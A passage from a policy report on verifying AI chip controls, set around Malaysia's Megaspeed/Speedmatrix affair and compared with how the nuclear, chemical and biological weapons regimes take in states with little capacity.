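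Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all carried out inspections or reviews and found no evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it added that it had hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance independently. Later that month the US put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies on a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion rather than proof of it.

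The Malaysian government changed its position within days. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said nobody had given the ministry evidence of a breach of Malaysian law. Two days later he said he could not see which law would apply if the company bought GPUs for its own use in data centres, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 13 November the ministry said that it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country, that its visits to Speedmatrix's sites had been routine, and that it had never cleared the company.

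The ministry could have avoided the last part of this confusion by publishing what its officials did on those visits. The Business Times asked which sites they had visited and what they had found, but received no reply before publication. A visit in which officials don't count the servers is weak evidence, but the company can still mention it to customers and journalists.

The 200 shipments ended in June 2025, just before Malaysia began to require export permits. If some of those servers went straight on to China, exporting them without a permit was probably not an offence in Malaysia, though a false customs declaration would have been.

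### Why a landlord may not know who uses the chips

Many Malaysian operators sell colocation, renting space, power, cooling and a network connection to tenants who bring their own machines. The New York Times alleged an arrangement in which YTL was the landlord, Speedmatrix the tenant and Alibaba the user. A landlord knows who signed the lease, how much electricity the tenant's racks draw and which technicians have passes. It normally can't read the tenant's encrypted traffic or see the tenant's customer accounts. The tenant knows whom it bills, but that customer may resell the computing power to someone else.

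Malaysian law never required operators to find out. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, points out in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that most operators are also bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients. He wants a confidential reporting channel so that the authorities can identify the sites affected without exposing commercial secrets. Nvidia had stricter requirements than the government. It made its cloud partners provide some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

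The US rule is meant to get this information to chip sellers. A seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses or doesn't know, the rule treats the seller as knowing of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt. The rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country if that customer trains a model for a Chinese company.

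The rule leaves some practical questions open. If an operator rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each has 6.3 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether to add them up. It may also be unclear who needs the licence when one company owns the building and another owns the chips. YTL says the rule doesn't affect its colocation services.

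### What Malaysia plans to collect

Malaysia is drafting a law that would make data centres disclose their location, operator, main cloud customers, electricity use and number of imported GPUs. It would cover only GPUs under US export controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that this law is separate from a broader data centre bill, which the Digital Ministry expects to bring to Parliament in 2027. Operators may therefore have to meet the US government's February deadline before Malaysia can compel them to disclose anything.

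In the meantime the ministry is asking for information about customers. On 12 November Johari said the US authorities could always check with his government if they needed confirmation, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which cites the national news agency Bernama. When he answered questions in late November, the ministry had no details from operators about customers based in China. On 1 December he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the US for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

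A count of GPUs will be of limited use unless operators also report the chip model. Five hundred H100s total 7.9 million TPP, which is below the American limit, but 500 B300s total 27 million, more than twice the limit. Johari has not said whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, an inspector who finds 500 chips can't tell whether they are the 500 that the operator imported. Electricity figures can't confirm this either, because the same amount of power can supply very different numbers of chips.

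A register that covers only American-controlled chips saves paperwork and gives the US government what it wants. But a company could run a restricted model on Chinese-made chips, which would not be on the register.

The register also wouldn't prevent the theft of a model's weights. None of the public allegations about Speedmatrix involves stolen weights. The US rule isn't about them either, and it removes the export control on weights that the Diffusion Rule had created, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia's experience therefore doesn't show whether its data centres could keep out a foreign intelligence service, or whether its police would answer an alarm in time. It is relevant to restricted models because a government that doesn't know who the tenants are can't ask them which models they run.

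### Law, data, staff or will?

Malaysian law required no permit to import the chips, no disclosure of who used them and no approval for renting them to Chinese companies. The ministry could visit a site, but it had little information to check what it saw against.

The law only partly explains the lack of data. The New York Times found Speedmatrix's shipments in trade records, and The Business Times found another, from November 2025, in a commercial database. If journalists could identify an importer by name, the customs department probably had papers that would have let the ministry do the same, though they may not have shown which chips were in each server. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade figures showed a gap of more than $3 billion, which would also have justified some questions. Apparently nobody in the government was responsible for combining these records.

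There is less evidence about staff. AMRO describes a shortage of skilled workers in the data centre industry, made worse because many Malaysians leave for Singapore, but it doesn't discuss inspectors. At the rate assumed earlier for site visits, checking the 55 operating sites would take 1,650 working days a year, or about eight full-time posts. Malaysia could find eight people to count servers, given that its government approved $30 billion of data centres in nine months. Tracing ownership takes rarer skills. For example, Megaspeed listed MSFusion, one of the blacklisted firms, as its subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was a company in the Cayman Islands.

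A lack of political will explains most of the delay. Data centres brought in a third of new investment, and examining their customers closely could only have put some of that investment at risk. Malaysia began to require export permits after pressure from Washington, and announced the disclosure law after the Megaspeed affair had made headlines. By 18 November, Johari was telling operators to comply with US rules or not operate in Malaysia.

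Renting chips to Chinese companies broke no Malaysian law, and the ministry says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It wasn't clear that renting the chips broke American law either. The Bureau of Industry and Security now claims a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Malaysia could hardly have enforced a prohibition that American lawyers still dispute. But it could have asked who was importing the chips, which would not have stopped any lawful business.

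Private companies acted faster than the state once their own access to American technology was at risk. Nvidia reportedly told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers. Malaysia's investment agency could only advise operators to shut out the seven blacklisted companies, but by 3 December DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). This kind of pressure can remove a suspect tenant within days, but the host government doesn't learn from it what the tenant was doing.

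### Singapore ended up on the same list

Singapore is richer than Malaysia and acted earlier. It has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of data centres in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Its authorities were investigating Megaspeed and six people while Malaysia was still waiting for evidence or a formal request from abroad. They did not need a law on data centres, because they are examining whether servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia ended up somewhere other than where the exporters had declared.

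Singapore began looking into the case in 2025 and had not finished by November 2026. It complained that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States. The new US rule then put Singapore under the same licence requirement as Malaysia. Singapore's record may still help its companies get individual licences, because the Bureau will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement.

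In both countries, a data centre with an American parent can import the same chips without a licence. The exporter must file a monthly report of the parties, product, quantity and destination. The US government will therefore soon hold part of the list that Johari asked for and can decide whether to share it.

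## How have nuclear, chemical and biological regimes included states with little capacity?

Malaysia had to ask another government who was importing AI chips into its territory. A state should not have to do this for uranium, because any state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must account for its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check it. Many of these states have no reactor and only a handful of officials who understand the subject. Treaties on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and biological weapons also include such states, but they differ in how much they require and in who does the measuring.

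### Accounts that an outside body checks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs the nuclear checks, or nuclear safeguards, which have nothing to do with the safeguards on an AI model. According to the IAEA, a state under a comprehensive agreement, the usual kind, must set up a national accounting system and base its reports on it. Each facility lists the type, amount, location and physical form of everything it holds, as Krawec explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). The agency then does much the same sum as a shopkeeper taking stock:

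missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

The sum also works for chips. Suppose the company with the 10-megawatt site starts the year with 6,000 chips, receives 500 and sends 200 away. It should have 6,300, so if inspectors count 6,250, it has to explain where the other 50 went. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted exactly. A plant that handles uranium powders and liquids can never measure its stock perfectly, so a small gap there may mean nothing.

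The IAEA compares the state's reports with its inspectors' findings and with other information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field checks, collected nearly 1,000 samples, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It monitored sites between checks with these seals and nearly 1,400 cameras. The previous year's checks covered more than 1,300 sites, by the IAEA's count, an average of about 2.3 checks per site.

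A small state therefore needs an office that keeps honest accounts and the legal power to require sites to admit inspectors, but not its own laboratory or satellite.

### Lighter duties for states that hold little

A safeguards agreement would be a lot of paperwork for a country whose only nuclear material is in a few hospitals and universities. Such a state can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the agreement's detailed duties. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the state must have very little nuclear material to qualify, and none in a nuclear facility. The limit for natural uranium, for example, is ten tonnes.

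The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025 had a small quantities protocol.

The original protocol suspended too many safeguards. A state did not have to send the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material, and the agency could not send inspectors, so it had no good way to check whether the state still held little enough to qualify. In 2005 the IAEA's board approved a revised text that restored the initial report and the right to inspect, and closed the protocol to states that had or planned a nuclear facility.

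The board could not impose the revision on states that had already signed, so the agency had to ask each one to agree. Twenty years later, 86 states had the revised text and 13 still had the original. Five states, including Zambia, had switched in the previous 12 months, so a government with few specialists can make the change.

The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep the original protocol. In 2024 it reached conclusions for 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 all had the original protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The penalty is mild because the agency isn't accusing these states of anything, but a government that wants to buy a reactor may find the lack of a conclusion awkward.

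Saudi Arabia was planning nuclear power while still under a protocol meant for states with almost no nuclear material. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), it still hadn't accepted the revised text in September 2023. That month, its energy minister told the IAEA's annual conference that it had decided to give up the protocol altogether, which it did sometime between July 2024 and June 2025. The delay was a problem even if Saudi Arabia was hiding nothing, because the IAEA lacked the ordinary means of checking for nearly two decades after its board identified the flaw.

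An agreement on AI chips could set lighter duties for states with few chips without repeating this mistake. Such a state could send a short list of its chips once a year and accept an occasional visit. The lighter terms would end automatically when sales records showed that its stock had passed a set limit, so nobody would have to persuade the government to give them up. The state would have to submit its first list and grant the right to visit at the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it qualified.

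The IAEA also adjusts its effort to what each state could do. Its staff work out every route by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb, then estimate how long each would take. They class two years or less as near term, two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term. They do more checks on short routes and on those that involve the most sensitive material. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped to define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that staff would use the same assumptions for every state.

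By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. The agency uses the same method for all of them but gives them different amounts of attention, which it calls differentiating "without discrimination". The AI Diffusion Rule was less even-handed, because its limits on storing weights depended partly on where a company was based.

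These measures don't produce quick or complete answers. A state can sign an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to look for undeclared activities. If the agency finds no sign of any, it can draw its most favourable conclusion about the state. It had done so for 75 states, while 63 others with both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force were still waiting, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

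### Help in building the office

A light protocol reduces a state's work but does not eliminate it. The IAEA acknowledges that many states have weak laws and too little expertise and money for the remaining work, and that some national authorities lack the power to oversee their own accounting systems. In 2020 it started COMPASS, a programme to help states over several years instead of through separate training courses.

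A visiting team first examines six areas:

- laws and regulations
- accounting for nuclear material
- import and export controls
- information systems
- inspections
- staff and training

The IAEA and the government then agree on a work plan, and the agency finds up to three partner states with suitable experience. In Bangladesh, trainers ran a mock inspection at the Rooppur nuclear power plant. Ghana got help reviewing its nuclear law.

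Malaysia was one of seven countries in the pilot, which ended in March 2023. An official in its nuclear department told the IAEA that COMPASS had been "a game changer". In two years it had helped her department review its regulations, write technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improve its training. Praise in the agency's own publication is weak evidence, but the official described specific work, and Malaysia's trade ministry has yet to do similar work for AI chips. A state can evidently build a competent office for one technology while having almost nothing for another.

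COMPASS is small, however. It added four countries in 2024, bringing the total to 11 in about six years. The new group received 16 activities in the first year, including launch events, and one of the four, Bolivia, did not have its assessment until March 2025. The programme also depends on voluntary contributions. Eighteen states and the European Commission were partners by then, but only nine states had contributed funds to the new cycle. One of the nine was Saudi Arabia, which had received help in the pilot.

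### Sensors that every member can use

The organisation set up to monitor the nuclear test-ban treaty asks even less of a small state's experts, because it does most of the measuring itself. The treaty lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. The stations record ground vibrations, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and traces of radioactive material. The organisation pays for most of the stations, and the host country provides the site and often the local operators.

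The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which looks for events that might be explosions. Members can get both the raw readings and the analysis. A member that wants to check the analysis can set up a national data centre, which may be only a few specialists with computers. The organisation trains staff for these centres. A member without one can still read the reports from Vienna.

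The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. A small government could get the same readings as the United States or China, so it didn't have to take their word for what had happened. Malaysia, by contrast, has no right to see the monthly reports that chip exporters send to Washington.

Nearly 180 states have ratified the test-ban treaty, but it can't come into force until all 44 states on a specified list ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, haven't. The sensors are already operating, but the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it is in force, so the organisation can't send a team to investigate an unclear reading.

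The sensors also rely on an underground explosion shaking the ground thousands of kilometres away. A data centre sends out no signal that a station in another country could pick up, so most of the sensors for AI would have to be inside the building or on its power supply. States could copy the practice of sharing data openly more easily than the sensor network, for instance by buying satellite images together and giving every member the originals.

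### Chemical plants and short-notice inspections

The chemical weapons treaty covers an industry that is mostly private and mostly harmless. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance, has 193 member states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that each member state must set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and enforce the treaty through national laws.

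In the chemical regime, duties grow with each site's output. For one group of chemicals with large commercial uses, a country must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and sites that make more than 200 tonnes can receive routine inspections. A country with no such plants has little to report, but its national authority still has to find out whether there are any. This may be hard for a small ministry with no list of chemical companies.

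The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) provides inspectors and trains national officials and emergency teams. It sends samples that need analysis elsewhere to laboratories that have passed its tests, most of which are in Europe, North America and Asia. The OPCW has a cooperation programme for Africa, but a laboratory needs expensive instruments and practised chemists to pass. A state without such a laboratory can still be a full member, but it has to accept results from laboratories in other states, including results about its own territory.

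Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of another, at as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection. Formally, this gives a small state the same power as a large one. Yet no state used it in the treaty's first two decades, perhaps because accusing another government does serious diplomatic damage, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser.

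The OPCW also cannot force its members to comply. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. The members suspended its rights in April 2021, but Russia protected it in the UN Security Council, and Wasil and colleagues describe the case as largely unresolved. A host state that joins a similar AI agreement should expect inspectors to be much better at establishing facts than at changing the behavior of a government with such protection.

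### Annual reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 member states. Since 1987 they have been supposed to report by 15 April each year on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. In recent years roughly half have done so. The convention has no penalty for states that fail to report and no inspectors to check whether the reports are true.

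According to Wasil and colleagues, the convention's support office has three full-time staff, which is one for every 60 or more member states, and they have other work to do as well. The office can't tell whether a missing report means that a government is hiding something or, as is probably more common, that nobody in the health or foreign ministry had time to fill in the form.

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. It employed more than 50,000 people and produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned its scale only from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989. The programme was already 14 years old when the annual reports began, so flaws in the reports can't fully explain why its scale stayed hidden. But the Soviet Union was able to continue it for years afterwards under a system that relied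 on what the Soviet Union reported about itself.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the 1990s discussing inspections, but the United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States objected that inspections could expose companies' secrets and that a cheating state could still hide its work at sites it did not have to declare. Both objections also apply to inspections of data centres.

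### What two studies take from these cases

Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA, the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention with the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate export controls. Their main lesson for AI is that an agreement needs strong verification. They contrast the IAEA and the OPCW, which have inspection powers, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none.

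Five cases can't settle this, particularly since pathogens are also much harder to track than reactors. The IAEA's record supports the more modest claim that a body with inspectors can turn a tip into evidence. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. IAEA inspectors then went in and confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The biological convention has no inspectors, so it could not have done the same with a defector's story. Inspectors still need access, however. In June 2026 the European Union complained that Iran's lack of cooperation had left the IAEA unable to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared.

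Wasil and colleagues also point out that these bodies offer their members benefits. The IAEA helps states use nuclear technology peacefully, and the OPCW does the same for chemistry. This help matters most to governments that don't feel threatened by the weapons in question and would otherwise see membership only as paperwork. The study doesn't show how many states joined for the help, and many might have joined anyway.

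Small states also have some say in governance. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, 13 go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and member states elect the other 22, taking regional balance into account. The OPCW's council gives each region a fixed share of seats, although some seats in each region go to the states with the largest chemical industries.

Krawec examines 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools and asks whether each has a counterpart for AI models or computing power. She leaves aside whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI". For each tool, she judges how technically difficult it would be, whether it needs several governments, who would want to use it, and whether it could be ready within about a year.

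| IAEA tool | Possible version for AI | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A shared collection of company announcements, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary extra reporting by states | Developers publish incidents, outside audits and results of attacks on their own models | Medium |
| Itemised list of material at each site | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware at each data centre | Low |

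The database is the most useful of these for a state with a small office. The IAEA's version collects new items automatically twice a day, and its analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they cover. A ministry could spare that time or share the work with its neighbours. Such a database might have alerted Malaysia to Megaspeed's shipments, which journalists found in trade records.

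Krawec rates hardware lists low because she assumes that only an international body with legal powers could demand them. That seems too pessimistic. Malaysia is already drafting a law to make data centres report their imported GPUs, and it doesn't need a treaty to do so. Comparing countries' lists would require an international body, but national lists could come first, much as the nuclear system relies on national accounts of nuclear material.

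### Where the comparison with AI fails

Krawec notes that people often reject the nuclear comparison in general terms, because the technology, the enforcement and the role of governments all differ. For a restricted model, the first problem is that stocktaking does not detect copying. An inspector can detect the theft of a kilogram of uranium because the closing stock is a kilogram short. If someone copies a model's weights, the laboratory still has its own copy, so the inspector finds no discrepancy.

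Setting a state's duties by how much it holds also fails for model weights, because a single copy is the complete model. The IAEA can apply light safeguards to a state with a few tonnes of natural uranium because turning it into a bomb takes large plants and, usually, years. A laboratory with one copy of a restricted model can use it the same day. Zambia could reasonably get light terms for a few hundred chips, but not for the weights of a model that can break into power grids, however few machines it had.

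Chips are also in far more places than nuclear material is. One estimate (see the section on inspections) puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. At the IAEA's average of 2.3 checks a site, inspectors would have to make 23,000 to 69,000 visits a year, mostly to data centres used for ordinary commercial work.

Private ownership sets AI apart from chemicals less than it first appears, because the OPCW has inspected private chemical plants since the 1990s. Governments can open company sites to inspectors if they pass the necessary laws. Protecting secrets is harder, because an inspector who obtains a model's weights has the dangerous technology itself, whereas one who learns how a factory makes a solvent can damage one company's business.

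The speed of change may be a bigger problem. After more than 20 years, some states have still not replaced a defective nuclear protocol. Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement has to agree to changes, and Russia has used this rule to hold up additions to the lists of controlled goods. Anthropic expected other companies to match its Mythos model within a year. A treaty that named particular models or abilities would probably be out of date before most members had ratified it, so the text would have to let a technical body change the limits without a new round of signatures.

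Defenders of the comparison reply that large sets of chips are visible and countable, and that few firms make the chips. This is a good reply, within limits. A country can mine uranium on its own territory, but almost all advanced chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer. The biggest sites need cooling equipment that satellites can see. The same estimate gives only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Inspecting all of them as often as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites would take at most about 3,050 visits a year, close to the number the agency makes now.

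An inspectorate of that size could monitor the machines that train the largest models, but it would have little chance of finding a stolen copy running on two servers in an office. The closest nuclear equivalent to model weights is the design of a bomb, not the uranium inside it. The IAEA keeps no inventory of bomb designs, and the governments that have them rely on secrecy, locked rooms and vetted staff to protect them.

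## Does the ability to verify decide which states take part?

Almost every state belongs to the chemical weapons treaty, but few have a laboratory that can test samples for it. An AI agreement would probably attract a similar mix of states. A shortage of specialists therefore need not keep a state from joining, but it does limit what the state can do as a member.

### Members, hosts and inspectors

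A member signs the agreement, sends reports, pays its share and votes. An inspected host also opens data centres on its territory to outsiders. An inspector takes the measurements and has to defend the results if anyone disputes them.

| Role | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Member | A few officials, and technical advice they can trust |
| Inspected host | Legal power to enter sites, honest customs and electricity records, and an office of about four people for ten sites |
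| Inspector | Specialists, instruments, trusted computers, and a way to protect other people's secrets |

Zambia would be little more than a member for now, while Malaysia would also be a busy host. A common body could recruit inspectors from any member state, even one without its own inspectorate. A Kenyan engineer on its staff would answer to the body and not to the Kenyan government, but might later bring home skills that are hard to learn on a course.

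Weak capacity does the most damage when a state hosts AI chips. A government can decide not to train inspectors, but it becomes a host as soon as a foreign company sets up a data center in its territory, even if it has no one to supervise the chips.

### How weak capacity could keep a state out

The cost of reporting would probably deter few governments. At the $50,000 salary assumed earlier, an office of four costs $200,000 a year, and a state with no large groups of chips could send a one-page return. The greater difficulty may be that the two or three officials who would do the reporting already fill in the nuclear, chemical and biological forms.

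A government may also fear that inspectors will find it in breach because of an honest mistake. Suppose that each data centre's declaration has a 2% chance of containing an error serious enough to look like cheating, and that errors at different sites are independent. The chance of at least one such error among n sites is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Chance of an error at each site | 1 site | 10 sites | 55 sites |
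|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 94% |

If Malaysia kept poor records, its 55 operating data centres could produce an apparent violation nearly every year, giving it a reason to stay out or declare as little as possible. A state with one site would have much less to worry about. An agreement could easily reduce the worry by giving states a few months to correct their declarations without penalty.

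Judging other people's evidence takes more skill than filling in a form. A richer partner might tell a host state that electricity readings from one of its data centres show secret training. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, the detection program had a 1% false-alarm rate with five minutes of readings. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a monitor with that rate would raise about three false alarms a day at an honest site. An official who knows this will ask for a full day of readings, but one who doesn't may accuse an innocent company, or reject good evidence because it comes from a government he distrusts.

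Inspections can also expose secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the information needed to check an AI agreement is hard to separate from information a rival would like to have. Records of chips, their use and their network traffic could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings it uses for national security work. Data that look harmless now may reveal more in five years, when better AI systems can analyse them.

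Daley proposes protecting inspected parties through "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to reveal whether a party is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

Small states have an additional problem with filterability, because someone has to examine the inspectors' equipment and software on the host's behalf, which is nearly as difficult as operating them. A host without staff who can do this has to trust the inspectors or pay an outside expert, and either choice may be uncomfortable if the same building holds government tax records.

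### Why most states could join anyway

Existing treaties include many governments besides the most capable ones. Nearly every state has joined the chemical and biological weapons treaties, so differences in capacity can't explain much about who joins them.

Some of the best-known states outside nuclear treaties are technically capable. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four built nuclear weapons, so a lack of people who could keep accounts of uranium does not explain their absence. The United States and China can monitor nuclear tests better than almost any other state, but they still have not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

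A state with few chips gives up very little by accepting limits on them, and it may gain information about its neighbours, training for its officials and a vote. Under the US export rule of November 2026, a government that wants to keep buying chips may also feel pressure to join a monitoring regime rather than risk tighter controls.

When an agreement demands little of its members, however, joining it can mean very little. Many members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, send no annual report. An AI agreement could attract many such members and still produce little information about where the chips are. A state's stakes in restricted models also won't stay low, because it needs only two ordinary AI servers to run one.

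### Unable or unwilling?

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether states break treaties because they can't comply or because they don't want to. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), thought that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. They traced much non-compliance to unclear treaty language, limited capacity, and the time that social and economic changes take. A government may pass the required law but have no staff to apply it. They therefore favored clarifying treaties and offering technical help over punishment.

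Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that good compliance records show little, because many treaties require states to do only slightly more than they would have done anyway. The important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it changes behaviour. A deeper agreement makes cheating more rewarding, so it needs stronger enforcement.

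The logic of their reply fits into a simple inequality. A state that cares only about material gains keeps a rule when

G < p × L,

where G is what it would gain by cheating, p is the chance that others catch it, and L is what it loses if they do. Suppose that a host earns $50 million a year from a tenant that an agreement would exclude, and inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing. The loss has to exceed $250 million to deter the host. Courses for its customs officers make the host better able to comply, but they don't change its gain from looking away.

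Statistical evidence gives some support to Chayes and Chayes on administrative duties. In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2015) studied which members of the UN Convention against Torture submitted their required reports. Institutional capacity helped explain reporting, but so did a government's commitment to human rights and whether neighbouring countries reported. Regular reporting by neighbouring countries may therefore help a small ministry as much as another training course would.

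Export controls are a closer comparison for AI chips. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every state to control exports of materials useful for weapons of mass destruction. *Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early and colleagues, 2011) compared how far countries had adopted such controls and found that capacity was an important reason for the differences.

These studies can't fully separate ability from willingness. Capable governments tend to be richer and trade more, so they may have other reasons to adopt controls. Neither study measures whether a state would let foreigners inspect a commercially valuable site.

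Each account fits part of Malaysia's record. Chayes and Chayes better explain why its nuclear department improved once the IAEA helped, while Downs and his colleagues better explain why the government did little about AI chips, which brought in far more investment, until the United States applied pressure.

A state's capacity therefore probably affects how well it takes part more than whether it joins. Money and training should fix missing reports and poor records. They will do little to change the behavior of a government that would lose a large investor if it kept good records, or of a great power that doesn't want inspectors in its laboratories.

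### Who had signed what by late November 2026

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal for international oversight of the most capable AI models. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The signatories included William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, and ministers or heads of government from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both important hosts of data centres.

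*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes two requests that bear directly on states with few specialists. It asks governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models reach certain levels of ability.

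An institution that "enables" verification might send its own inspectors or only publish methods for others to use. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister compared the proposed body to the IAEA, which suggests that he had something stronger in mind than publishing methods. But the call creates no agency, sets no technical thresholds and binds nobody, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

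The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call at its launch. By the estimates given earlier, the United States and China have between 82% and 90% of the world's AI computing power, so the signatories could inspect one another thoroughly and still miss most of that power. Malaysia and India did not sign either, nor did anyone from Latin America. The call remains open to other leaders.

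cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports a different criticism, from the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have and to hold developers liable. This is sensible advice for governments with authority over a major developer or a large market. Kenya has neither, so it has more to gain from an international body even if that body arrives late.

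China has built a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it. The founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

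WAICO has a stronger legal basis than the leaders' call because its founding agreement is a treaty, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). However, a treaty can bind members to an organisation's rules without allowing anyone to inspect those members. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as cooperation, governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, with no mention of inspections. Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO and also signed the leaders' call, so states evidently do not have to choose between them.

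At the United Nations, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres used the meeting to announce a network for building AI skills and a Global Fund for AI. Either could pay for the training a small state needs. Guterres is leaving office, though, so this depends largely on his successor and on who contributes to the fund.

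Guterres also backed the idea of an institution that could enable verification, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). At the same time, the UN panel published its first brief on AI safety and loss of human control. Such a brief helps a ministry judge what others say about the technology in general, but the ministry can't use it to find out what a particular data centre is doing.

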